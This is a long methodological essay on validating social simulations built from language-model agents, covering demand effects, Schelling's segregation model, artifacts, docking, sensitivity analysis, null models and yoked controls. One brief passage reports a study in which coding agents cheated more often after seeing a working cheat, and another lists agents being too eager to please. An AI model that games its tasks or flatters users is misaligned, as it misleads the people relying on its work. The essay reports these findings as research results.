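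A model's account of its own motives is less useful. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using simulated participants to find flaws in surveys, cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always explain its final answer. In the social-balance experiment, the prompt required the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have guided the answer. People have a milder form of this problem. Orne thought they respond to demand largely without knowing it. An agent may therefore act on the hypothesis without mentioning it, or mention it but choose for other reasons.

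The line between a hint and an order is also less clear for a model. A person who reads "we expect people to give more" can ignore it, but a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an order. The bounds could then become too wide to exclude anything. In the telephone game, the instruction to pass a message on "as inaccurately as possible" was an explicit order, so the agents' response to it measures obedience more than sensitivity to cues. Researchers would do better to start with the mildest wording that changes an agent's guess about the hypothesis.

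The problem is worse in groups of agents. Orne expected an unclear purpose to lead different people to different guesses, which would partly cancel out. Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same guess from the same prompt. A small influence that would go unnoticed among 24 volunteers could move all 24 agents in the same direction, which would look like a consensus.

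## The view from agent-based modelling: ask which assumptions carry the result

People who build agent-based models, the older kind of simulation in which agents follow coded rules, would say that every simulated result follows from what somebody put in. They would give this reply to critics who, on finding a telling sentence in a prompt, often conclude that the researchers put the result in by hand. Epstein (2005) makes the point formally in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*. Every run of an agent-based model is a strict deduction, with the starting state and the rules as premises and the final pattern as a theorem. This is true even when the model uses random numbers, because the computer produces those numbers from a fixed formula and a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same run again.

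Agent-based modelers ask which assumptions a pattern needs and which could change without affecting it. They see little point in asking whether the pattern was already in the simulation, because in some sense it always was. Most of their tools also work for language model agents, though a few become much harder to use.

### Twelve households on a ring

The standard example is a model of residential segregation. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) lists several causes of segregation, including the practices of organizations, but studies only the interplay of individual choices. In the model, two kinds of people live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbors of their own kind moves. Even slight intolerance can produce segregation. American Scientist (2013) describes how households that would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80% of their neighbors are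 like them.

A much smaller version is easy to follow by hand. Six X households and six O households live on a ring with twelve places, under four rules:

1. A household's neighbors are the two on its left and the two on its right.
2. A household is content if at least two of those four are its own kind.
3. At each step, a discontented X and a discontented O swap places, provided that both will be content afterwards.
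4. The process stops when no such pair is left.

If the two kinds alternate, everyone is content. Now suppose that the households in places 6 and 7 trade homes for some unrelated reason.

| Event | Places 1 to 12 | Discontented places | Average share of like neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O X O X O X O | None | 50% |
| 6 and 7 trade homes | X O X O X X O O X O X O | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 42% |
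| 4 and 6 swap | X O X X X O O O X O X O | 2, 9 | 50% |
| 2 and 9 swap | X X X X X O O O O O X O | 11, 12 | 67% |
| 11 and 12 swap | X X X X X O O O O O O X | None | 75% |

Place 12 is next to place 1, so the last row forms two solid blocks. No household required more than half of its neighbors to be like itself, and no rule mentions segregation. The pattern also depends on interaction, because each move changes other households' neighborhoods. It therefore counts as emergent under the working definition, even though it follows entirely from the rules.

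The third rule doesn't specify which pair swaps first. Three of the four swaps possible after the trade lead to complete segregation. In the fourth, 6 and 7 trade back, which restores the alternating ring. If a modeler made the seemingly minor choice to let the closest pair swap first, integration would return every time after this disturbance, without any change in the households' preferences.

Full-sized versions are similarly sensitive to their assumptions. A teaching version, *The Schelling model of segregation*, shows that changing how a household judges a possible new home can alter the outcome dramatically. Sociologists have also argued about the threshold in the second rule, and even in a model this simple, it took a published exchange and corrected code to work out what that assumption contributes. Bruch and Mare claimed in 2006 that segregation largely disappears if people respond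 smoothly to small changes in a neighborhood's makeup. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) disputed this in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*. In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare corrected errors in their code and accepted a point about smooth preferences when people respond strongly enough, but maintained that the shape of preferences matters.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

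Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." A set of agents and rules has generative sufficiency if running it produces the pattern to be explained. Epstein considers this necessary but not enough for an explanation, since a model can produce the right pattern in an absurd way. Epstein's example is a simulation of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest. If the simulated households reached the correct settlement pattern by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, nobody would accept that as the explanation.

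Several sensible sets of rules may also produce the same pattern. In the naming game, for example, simple agents that prune their word lists reach agreement, and so do language model agents that keep a record of their last five rounds. To choose between such sets of rules, Epstein recommends experiments on individual behavior. Epstein's later essay, *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), proposes searching for alternatives with software that evolves many sets of rules toward one target pattern.

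A successful run refutes the claim that the pattern requires some ingredient the model lacks. Schelling's model shows that segregation doesn't require strong intolerance, and the naming game shows that a shared convention doesn't require a leader. Neither result identifies the cause in any real case. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation came about in America.

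The 2023 essay also separates what a model generates from what its author assumes. Every model needs some assumptions, and it doesn't explain them. In Smallville, these include the Valentine's Day party.

### Assumptions nobody thought mattered

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) divides a model's assumptions into core and accessory ones. Core assumptions are those the modeler considers important to the model's purpose. Accessory assumptions, such as whether the cells of a grid are square or hexagonal, are there only because the program won't run without them. An error is a mismatch between what the program does and what its developer thinks it does. An artifact is a result that comes from an accessory assumption the developer thought irrelevant, even though the program works as intended.

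This is broader than an instruction artifact, since the assumption responsible for the result needn't be in the prompt. The closest-pair rule on the ring would be an artifact if the modeler attributed the outcome to the households' tolerance. Once the modeler discovers that the rule is responsible, Galán and colleagues no longer count it as an artifact, because their definition depends on what the modeler believes.

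Bin Tareaf found an artifact of this kind in SILICA's version of the naming game. Six of the twelve models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect one. In the five of these whose records survived, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first took this to mean that the agents were retrieving a convention instead of forming one.

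But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the scaffold replaced any unreadable reply with the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and made the replacement random. The same five models now took 75 to 129 interactions to settle on a name. They still chose the same name as before, so they favored the name itself and not just its position.

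The software recorded a convention when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions matched. In the fastest case, nearly all the disagreement must have occurred in the first 25 interactions, when each of the 24 agents had about two turns, so there was some negotiation but not much. The comparison also can't show how much the shuffled list and the random replacement each contributed, because they were introduced together.

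### Rebuilding the model

Another way to find hidden assumptions is to have somebody else rebuild the model. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, call this docking, after the docking of two different spacecraft. They tried to reproduce Axelrod's model of cultural change inside Sugarscape, a much larger simulation that Epstein and Axtell had written for other purposes.

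Axelrod's agents are villages on a square grid. Each has several cultural attributes, such as dress or language, with several possible values for each. At each step a village picks a neighbor and an attribute. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first copies the neighbor's value for an attribute on which they differ. Similar neighbors therefore become more similar, while neighbors with nothing in common don't influence each other. The run ends when all neighbors are either identical or completely different, and Axelrod then counts the cultural regions that remain.

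Eleven of the twelve comparisons between the two programs showed no statistically detectable difference. In the twelfth, on a grid of 20 by 20 villages, Axelrod's program left an average of 16.25 regions and the version rebuilt in Sugarscape left 9.23. The results differed because Sugarscape gave every village one turn per cycle, while Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so some villages had two turns before others had one. The team had noticed this difference in turn order at the start and judged it too small to matter. When they changed Sugarscape to match Axelrod's program, the discrepancy disappeared.

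Docking also let them test which assumptions Axelrod's result needed. With 100 stationary agents, the rebuilt model ended with an average of 21.3 cultures. When the agents could move and meet new neighbors, the average fell to 1.1, so lasting diversity in this model depends on some agents never meeting.

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards for calling two models equivalent. The models can produce numerically identical results, statistically indistinguishable distributions of results, or only the same relationships, such as a quantity that rises and then falls as the grid grows. The researchers point out that two models can seem to meet the second standard simply because a team did too few runs for a test to detect a difference.

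The two programmers spent about 60 hours on the exercise. An agent society might take longer because its scaffold has more parts. Rebuilding the scaffold can expose coding errors and choices that published descriptions may well omit, such as turn order. It cannot rule out recall or a model prior if both versions run on the same language model, because they share its training.

### Matching several patterns

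Pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and colleagues (2005) set out in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems*, relies on the fact that many models can reproduce one pattern but far fewer can reproduce several at once. A researcher collects several observations about the real system, preferably at different levels, and rejects any set of rules that fails to reproduce them together. Each observation can be quite weak on its own. The ecologists Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used six patterns that biologists had seen in real streams to compare three rules for how trout choose where to feed. Only the rule in which fish weighed growth against the risk of dying over a future period reproduced all six.

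The method suits the naming game because human groups show more than one pattern in it. They reach agreement, and a committed minority can overturn a convention once it reaches a critical size, which Bin Tareaf puts at 21% to 25% of the group. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Bin Tareaf could estimate the critical size for seven models, and none fell in the human range. Five needed 30% or more and two needed 20%. The two results at 20% are weak evidence of failure, because in a group of 24 the difference between 20% and 21% is about a quarter of an agent. The other five models formed conventions but clearly failed to match the human critical size.

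If one famous paper reports all five patterns, a language model trained on it might reproduce all five, so together they are weaker evidence than they would be for coded agents. At least one of the patterns should be one that nobody had published when the developers trained the model.

### Changing assumptions together

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the inputs change. The simplest kind varies one input at a time and holds the rest at their usual values. SILICA does this with features such as group size, memory length and the order in which the prompt lists the two actions. Swapping that order, which should be irrelevant, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

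Varying one input at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. Suppose that agents polarize only if their personas mention a party *and* the scaffold shows them mostly posts from their own side. A researcher who starts with neither feature and tests each one alone will see no polarization either time, and may wrongly conclude that neither contributes to it.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variation in the result among them. The share that belongs to input *i* alone is

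Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when that input is fixed and the others vary. In the example, let Y be 1 if the agents polarize and 0 if they don't, and let each feature be present half the time, independently of the other. Y is then 1 in a quarter of runs, and its variance is 3/16. The average result is 1/2 with party labels and 0 without them, so the variance of the averages is 1/16. The labels and the filter therefore each account for a third of the variation on their own, and the remaining third comes from their interaction.

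Testing every combination of features can take too many runs. SILICA varies eleven features, seven with two settings and four with three, so a full test would need 2⁷ × 3⁴ = 10,368 versions of a single game for each model, before any repeats. Bin Tareaf's whole study had 9,115 runs. Modelers usually test a well-chosen sample of combinations instead. For an agent society, it may be more practical to test every combination of just the three or four features that critics consider most suspicious.

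### What would appear anyway

A null model removes the process under test, keeps everything else, and shows what would appear without that process. For the ring of households, the simplest null model places the six Xs and six Os at random. Each neighbor then has a 5/11 chance, or about 45%, of being the same kind. Only 12 of the 924 possible arrangements are as segregated as the one in the table's last row, so random placement is unlikely to explain that result. But this comparison doesn't distinguish segregation produced by Schelling's households from segregation produced by a landlord who sorts tenants by type.

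Ecologists have argued about null models for decades. In the 1970s Jared Diamond proposed that competition between bird species determined which species lived on the same islands. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff objected in 1979 that nobody had worked out what chance alone would produce. Their remedy was to shuffle a table of species and islands while keeping the number of islands for each species and the number of species on each island the same. If the real table looks like the shuffled ones, it provides no evidence of competition.

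In *A Null Model for Null Models in Biogeography* (1984), Robert Colwell and David Winkler reported a flaw in this approach. They ran the shuffling tests on simulated islands, where they knew whether competition had occurred. The tests tended to miss competition because the species available for shuffling were the ones that had survived it. A species that rivals had driven off every island would be absent from the real table and from every shuffled one. They called this the Narcissus effect, because the pool of species already reflects the process that the null model is supposed to leave out.

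The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose that 24 agents play the naming game until all of them choose M, and a researcher tests for social influence by shuffling the final choices among the agents. Because influence has brought every agent to M, shuffling changes nothing and the test finds no influence. The null has to come from choices made before the agents interact, such as the first choices that Ashery and colleagues collected from agents with empty memories.

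Even those first choices come from a model trained on text by people who had been influencing one another for centuries. This doesn't matter for a claim about how agents affect each other, because the null run and the real run both include that history. But no language model can provide the baseline needed to test whether a norm could arise among agents with no social past.

### When the rule is a sentence

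All these tools assume that a modeler can change one rule and leave the rest alone. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, ask what happens to that assumption when a language model interprets the rules. They start with the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread. In its agent-based form, at every step an agent adopts the product if either of two random draws between 0 and 1 is low enough:

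first draw < p, or second draw < q × (share of neighbors who have adopted)

The number p stands for advertising and q for imitation. If simulated adoption is too slow, the modeler can raise either one, but each changes the shape of the curve differently.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the rule with conversation. Novy, a technology enthusiast, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist, talk about the product once a year, and each decides whether to adopt it. If adoption is too slow in this version, the researcher has no number to raise and must rewrite a persona, the memory system or the instructions, and can't know in advance what else will change. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are poorly suited to explaining how individual behavior produces social patterns, and better suited to uses where the conversation itself matters, such as training and mock negotiations.

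A coded rule contains only what its author wrote, but a persona prompt such as "cautious traditionalist" also brings in whatever the model associates with such people, perhaps age, income or a distrust of advertising. Each association is an accessory assumption that nobody listed. Developers add more assumptions through training. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, warn that training a model to be harmless can make its agents avoid conflict, so a simulation might fail to show polarization that would occur among people. The same prompt also amounts to a different rule in each model. Given the same prisoner's dilemma prompt, the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested cooperated at average rates from 0% to 100%.

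Still, Zeng and colleagues overstate the loss of control. Flint and colleagues recorded a model's choices in every possible memory state of a naming game, which turned its reading of the prompt into a rule, a table of probabilities that anyone can inspect and alter. De Marzo and colleagues reduced the opinions of nine models to two numbers, one for conformity and one for the model's own leaning. A researcher could estimate something like q for Stony by varying how many neighbors have adopted and counting how often Stony follows. This works when agents have a few options and short histories, but no table could cover every conversation that Novy and Stony might have. As a compromise, Taillandier and colleagues suggest running language models alongside coded rules in established modelling software.

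### When human data are needed

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations with language model agents in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and concluded that the main unsolved problem is validation, meaning evidence that a model is accurate enough for its purpose. Many of the studies relied for this evidence on whether the agents seemed believable. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to worsen the old difficulties of agent-based modelling, partly because nobody can see why an agent acted as it did. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that a convincing transcript can come from the wrong decision process. An agent may sound exactly like a voter or a patient but respond to incentives as no voter or patient would.

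Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They accept that results so far are limited and name five problems: agents are too uniform, biased, too eager to please, prone to reaching humanlike answers by unhumanlike means, and unreliable in new situations. But they think these problems can be solved and that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploration. Najarro and colleagues also defend exploration, but on the grounds that artificial life research has no human result to match.

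These positions are compatible if researchers are clear about what they are claiming. A claim that something is possible, such as agreement without a leader, needs no human data, because one sound run establishes it. A pilot study used only to choose which experiment to run on people does not need to match human data in advance either, because that experiment will provide the check. Researchers do need human data when they claim that people behave as the simulated agents do, or that a policy would affect people in the same way. Those data must cover the same part of the process as the claim.

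In SILICA's public goods game, for example, four players receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer points. On average, people contribute about half their points at first and around 15% by the end. Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching if its average was reliably within ten percentage points of the human figure.

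Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched in the first round, but none did in the last. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three, and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which started at 15% instead of half. So no model got both the starting level and the direction right.

The first-round matches may also mean less than they seem to. Qwen3-14B contributed half on average in the first and last rounds of every run, so it may have favored the midpoint. Human groups that average near one half usually include people who give everything and people who give nothing.

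A much simpler model did better. It used coded agents that contribute more when others do, a pattern economists had measured in people, and their contributions fell from 48% to 7%. That doesn't prove people follow this rule, for the reason Epstein gives, but it shows that the game itself doesn't prevent a decline.

Bin Tareaf also let players pay to punish one another. This raises contributions in human groups, but it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, by as much as 53% of the endowment. All of these models were small, and a frontier model's contributions might develop more like those of human groups. Still, a researcher who had checked only the first round would have approved eight models for a study of how cooperation develops, and the results would have been wrong for all eight.

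## Does the pattern need the agents to interact?

A null model of an agent society usually removes interaction between the agents. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, agents influenced one another in 92.6% of the studies that gave enough detail to judge, but that doesn't show that the reported patterns depended on interaction. Suppose 30 agents discuss a sugar tax and 28 end up in favor. If 28 of 30 copies of the same model also favor the tax when a researcher asks each one alone, the discussion may have contributed nothing.

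### From isolated agents to live ones

Researchers can remove interaction completely or in part. The table runs from the weakest control to the full society.

| Condition | What each agent receives | What a difference from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The same persona and question, with nothing from other agents | (Starting point) |
| Fixed statistics | A sentence from the researcher, such as "ten others chose A" | Information about others matters |
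| Yoked control | Messages recorded from another run | The content and timing of real messages matter |
| Live interaction | Messages from agents that can respond | Mutual influence matters |

If live agents polarize and isolated agents don't, the cause could be what the messages said, the extra text in the prompt, or the back-and-forth. Yoked agents also read real messages, so if they don't polarize either, the back-and-forth is the most likely cause.

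### Thirty rounds without a partner

Isolated agents usually answer once, while interacting agents write and read pages of text before their final answer. A fair comparison gives isolated agents as much to write and read. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) includes such a condition, and it changes the interpretation of the paper's main result.

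Each society had eight copies of one Qwen3 model, which had to divide a budget among five categories. Half the agents received a private brief with one set of priorities, and the other half received a brief with a different set. Each half then talked among itself for 30 rounds. Before and after these conversations, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up the changes in each agent's five trait scores and called the total "drift".

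| Condition | Drift, community grants | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Brief and 30 rounds alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Conversation raised drift by about 0.92 over the brief alone in both scenarios (P = 0.0008 and 0.0039), which Zheng and colleagues attribute to interaction. But the solo agents, which made as many model calls without a partner, showed 75% of that increase in one scenario and 78% in the other. The remaining gaps, 0.23 and 0.20, are not statistically significant, though with eight live runs and five solo runs per scenario, the experiment could easily have missed a modest social effect. Most of the increase still seems to come from having a long history in the prompt, whether or not a partner wrote part of it.

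Zheng and colleagues also repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, and the difference between conversation and brief alone grew to 1.23 and 1.09. This check does little to show whether partners matter, because any added text could produce a difference. An agent without a history gets the same prompt twice and, at temperature zero, gives the same answers twice, so its drift is always zero. The researchers did not run this check with the solo agents.

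One measure did differ between the live societies and the solo condition. The researchers asked the agents to state their beliefs every five rounds, and only in the live societies did the wording become more alike within each half than between the halves. That makes sense, because an agent reasoning alone can change its beliefs a lot but can't pick up another agent's phrases. This measure is also closer to the working definition of emergence, which concerns patterns across a population. A researcher who measures only how much each agent changed may attribute to interaction something that agents do by themselves.

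Zheng and colleagues count each society as one observation, because agents that share a history are not independent. In their data, treating the eight agents as separate observations would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

### Fixed messages and placebos

Adding a fixed message about other agents to an isolated agent's prompt tests whether that information is enough to produce the behavior. A placebo message, with irrelevant text of the same kind, tests whether any extra text would have the same effect. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) used both an isolated condition and a placebo. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas gave probabilities for five descriptions of gender stereotyping at work. In some rounds, each agent also saw its own last answer and the average of the others' answers.

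Liu measured how far each agent's answer moved from its previous position and divided that by the movement of isolated agents. The ratio was 0.80 with the messages, 0.98 without them, and 1.08 when Wikipedia text replaced the others' average. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the steadier answers. But the messages also told agents how much weight to give each source, for instance 60% to their own answer and 40% to the others', so the result comes partly from the instructions. Liu also acknowledges that an agent's own last answer might have steadied it without any information from neighbors.

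A message may affect an agent's behavior just as much when it isn't attributed to another agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that lone coding agents cheated more after seeing a working cheat, but attributing the cheat to a teammate in the prompt did not make them cheat more often still.

Some studies of group behavior use only fixed messages, with no interaction between agents. In a 2025 study of herd behavior by Cho and colleagues, an agent answered a multiple-choice question, read how many others had chosen each option, and could then switch its answer. The researchers had set those numbers in advance, and no other agent could respond. This design is a reasonable test of whether an individual conforms, and Asch's human experiments also used a scripted majority, but it can't show what a group of agents would do.

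Zhou and colleagues replaced the vote counts with a round-table discussion, from which the agent had to work out what the others thought. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with vote counts as with discussion (P < 0.0001, from 2,152 observations). If half of the agents switched after a discussion, for example, about 61% would have switched after reading vote counts.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the herd behavior was probably an artifact, although they report that it vanished only in some configurations. The redesign also changed several things at once. A vote count is clear and brief, while a discussion contains arguments and may leave an agent unsure how many others disagree with it. In a discussion, the agent might also persuade the others before they persuade it. Replaying a recorded discussion to an agent that can read it but can't take part could help separate these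 explanations.

### Yoked controls

That replay would be a yoked control. The naming game illustrates this well because its messages are single letters. Each yoked agent plays against the recorded choices of an earlier agent's partners. It gains points for matching them and keeps the usual memory of five rounds, but the recorded partners never react to it.

Suppose 24 yoked agents each get a recording from a different run, and half of those runs settled on one letter and half on another. Each agent will probably learn the letter in its own recording, so the 24 will remain divided. Because live groups reach agreement under the same rules, this division would show that a group needs live contact to agree, even though a recording is enough to teach one agent a letter.

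If all 24 recordings came from a single run, every agent would learn the same letter, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that live contact was unnecessary. The same would happen with Llama 3 70B and the letters Q and M, because M won all 40 original runs and nearly any recording would lead to M.

Full yoked controls seem to be rare in work on language model agents, though *replays* come close. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, agents switched between their two actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each agent could send one sentence before every move, the rate fell to 18.9%.

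To test what the message contributed, Lorè and colleagues took recorded games and recalculated the model's choice at each move. They gave the model the partner's real message, its own message under the partner's name, unrelated text, or no message. The rest of the history stayed the same, and the new choice did not affect later rounds. In Qwen, one of the four models, messages made each choice more certain and made the probabilities change less between rounds. The researchers treat this as a separate question from what happens in live games, where one altered move changes what both agents see afterward.

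Their replay keeps an agent's own history and changes only the latest message. This avoids a problem with yoked conversations, where a recorded reply may refer to something the new agent never said. A capable model could detect that its partner's replies don't respond to what it says, and that alone might change its behavior. The problem is smaller in games with short moves.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a yoked condition for small communicating networks trained from scratch. Each network normally receives its own last signal back, but a yoked network receives the signal it sent at the same moment of a different episode. This keeps the mix of signals identical and removes only their connection to current events. Software is starting to make such designs practical for language model agents. The platform in *GlossoGen* (2026) records every message and action,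 and lets researchers replay a run from any point or swap in a different agent.

### Starting societies from different opinions

Another approach keeps the interaction but varies the agents' starting opinions. The final average should follow the starting average if the group reaches its verdict by averaging its members' opinions, but groups with very different starting opinions should end in the same place if the verdict comes from the model prior. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) turns this into a test in which researchers run societies from several starting averages on a scale from 0 to 100, then fit a line that predicts the final average from the starting one.

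The mathematics comes from a standard model of opinion change. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a mixture of its neighbors' current opinions (with weight γ), the model prior *p* (with weight η), and its own starting opinion (with the remaining weight). If all agents have the same total influence, the group's average stops changing at a value *m\** that satisfies

m* = γm* + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp

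where *m₀* is the starting average. Solving for *m\** gives

m* = (1 − k)m₀ + kp, with k = η/(1 − γ)

So *k* measures how much the prior determines the result, and the slope of the line is 1 − *k*. Suppose the question is what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, and the model answers 71 when asked alone.

| Starting average | Final average if k = 0.9 | Final average if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
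| 15 | 65.4 | 15 |
| 90 | 72.9 | 90 |
| Slope | 0.1 | 1 |

With *k* at 0.9, a gap of 75 points shrinks to 7.5, and both groups end near 71. A prior in the middle of the scale makes the test more convincing, because groups that approach 71 from both sides can't be being stopped by the end of the scale. For the claim that the Earth is flat, the prior is close to 0, so a researcher can't easily tell a pull toward the prior from an effect of the scale's lower limit.

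Yang ran this question with five recent models. Qwen's slope was 0.00, Claude's 0.07 and GPT-5.5's 0.10, almost exactly as in the column for *k* = 0.9. DeepSeek and Gemini both had slopes of 1.01. But the results varied by fact, and the slopes for Claude and GPT-5.5 rose to 0.72 when the question was how much of the human body is water.

### Consensus on debatable and settled claims

Yang also used the test on the 2023 finding by Chuang, Rogers and colleagues that agents tend to converge on the scientific consensus. The table gives the difference between the final and starting averages, in points. The starting averages centered on about 48.

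| Topic or claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified organisms | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable topics, which also included remote work and social media, the groups hardly moved from their starting averages. On settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved most or nearly all of the way to the answer they give when alone. Gemini didn't move, even on whether the Earth is flat. Yang concludes that the 2023 study conflated two processes, averaging on debatable claims and movement toward the model's prior on settled ones, and that the balance between them depends on the model.

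The small shifts on debatable topics are weak evidence that the prior wasn't determining the outcome, because a model whose prior is near 48 would leave the average there anyway. The slopes, which Yang reports as close to 1, are better evidence. Yang calls the work a re-analysis, but it is a new experiment with much newer models. Its results make the same mixture of causes plausible in the original study but don't establish what the agents in that study were doing.

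The slope alone also can't establish whether the agents influenced one another. In Yang's model, averaging brings opinions closer together without changing their mean, so a group whose members ignored one another and kept their starting opinions would also have a slope of 1. To count as averaging, the opinions must also converge. A slope near 0 shows that the starting opinions didn't matter, but not that the agents would have reached the same answer without talking. They probably would have, because the answers to Yang's solo questions matched the values on which the groups converged. A firmer test would give isolated agents the same starting opinions and the same number of rounds.

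Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They had pairs of agents argue about twelve statements, from climate change to pizza, and measured both agents' opinions after each round. They then fitted a formula in which the expected change in an agent's opinion is a sum of several pulls. The two main ones are

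pull of the partner = α × (partner's opinion − own opinion)

pull of the prior = β × (model's preferred opinion − own opinion)

Both pulls fade over the rounds. The formula also accounts for a habit of agreeing with any statement and for the influence of the first opinion expressed. In all six models, the prior alone explained more of the changes than any other single factor. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's pull tended to be stronger than the prior's. These two models also changed their opinions least, so, as Brockers and colleagues point out, interaction looks important in them partly because the prior's pull is weak.

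### A neighbor or just a number

Yang also measured how strongly one agent responds to another. Yang showed an agent a neighbor's opinion at many values and recorded how far the agent's answer moved for each point of change, a measure Yang calls the coupling gain. It ranged from 0.15 for Claude to 0.43 for DeepSeek, so a ten-point change in the neighbor's opinion moved DeepSeek's answer by about four points.

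An impersonal number had nearly the same effect as a neighbor. In this comparison, DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbor and 0.50 with a number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. Agents may be treating a neighbor's opinion as more numerical evidence. They could still need to interact to reach agreement, since in a live society the numbers come from other agents. But calling this agreement peer pressure would be a mistake, and the result only weakly supports claims about social influence among people.

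The coupling gain also did not predict how larger groups behave. DeepSeek responded most to a single neighbor, but six DeepSeek agents that argued in ordinary sentences stayed far apart. Six Claude agents converged, as did six GPT-5.5 agents, though these models had the lowest gains. Yang also measured an agent's response to a whole group arguing in sentences. This response did predict convergence across 16 models, and its correlation with the final spread of opinions was −0.70. A control that uses numbers can therefore be badly misleading about a society whose agents use arguments.

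These results all come from one author, who used societies of six to ten agents and mostly three to five runs per condition. The largest differences, such as the 46-point difference on the flat Earth, are hard to attribute to chance. Testing the smaller differences between models would take more runs, and several of the slopes for individual facts varied widely between repetitions.

### Giving each agent its own list of names

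A shared prior can also produce agreement very quickly. Interaction seemed unnecessary in SILICA's naming game until Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list of names. Agreement then took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models. Gemma 2, for instance, needed 250 interactions instead of 130. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long.

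The count of seven may be too high, because Bin Tareaf also writes that R1-Distill took no longer than before. If it is one of the eight models, only six slowed by the stated amount. R1-Distill did switch its choice of name from A to E, so its earlier choice must have depended on something about the original setup, probably the order of the list.

A little arithmetic shows how much agreement a shared preference could produce without any interaction. Suppose 80% of agents choose A when they have no history, and the rest spread evenly over the other nine names. The chance that two of them match is

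0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.64

SILICA records a convention only when 95% of recent interactions match. Isolated agents would reach that level only if about 97.5% of them chose the same name. In this example, the preference makes A the likely winner, but the agents still have to interact for the matching rate to rise from 64% to 95%. Researchers can do the same calculation for any model by collecting first choices from agents with empty memories, provided each agent sees the list in its own order.

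The choice of name may therefore come almost entirely from the prior, while the final increase in agreement depends on interaction. If a study reports only that the group agreed, readers can't tell how much each contributed.

### Popular agents in a growing network

Sometimes a pattern survives when researchers change how agents learn about one another. In 2023, De Marzo and colleagues simulated a growing social network. One agent joined at each step, saw the names of the others and how many friends each had, and chose whom to befriend. They were looking for preferential attachment, the tendency of popular members to attract still more friends. In the classic model of it, the chance that a newcomer links to member *i* is

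friends of i / total of everyone's friend counts

This produces a broad distribution, in which most members have few friends and a few have very many. The language model agents produced one too, but only after the researchers shuffled the names, because the model was biased toward certain names.

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the simulation without friend counts. Newcomers talked with other agents one at a time and chose friends by their impressions, such as how friendly someone seemed. The broad distribution remained and no longer required shuffling. The exponents, which describe how quickly large friend counts become rare, were similar: 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one. A second pair of runs with reworded prompts gave 2.14 and 2.23.

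This result supports the original study, since the pattern doesn't depend on showing agents a popularity score. The similarity of the exponents is weaker evidence. For cost reasons, the new networks had 300 agents instead of 2,500. The confidence interval for the first difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, so networks with fairly different exponents would also have counted as similar.

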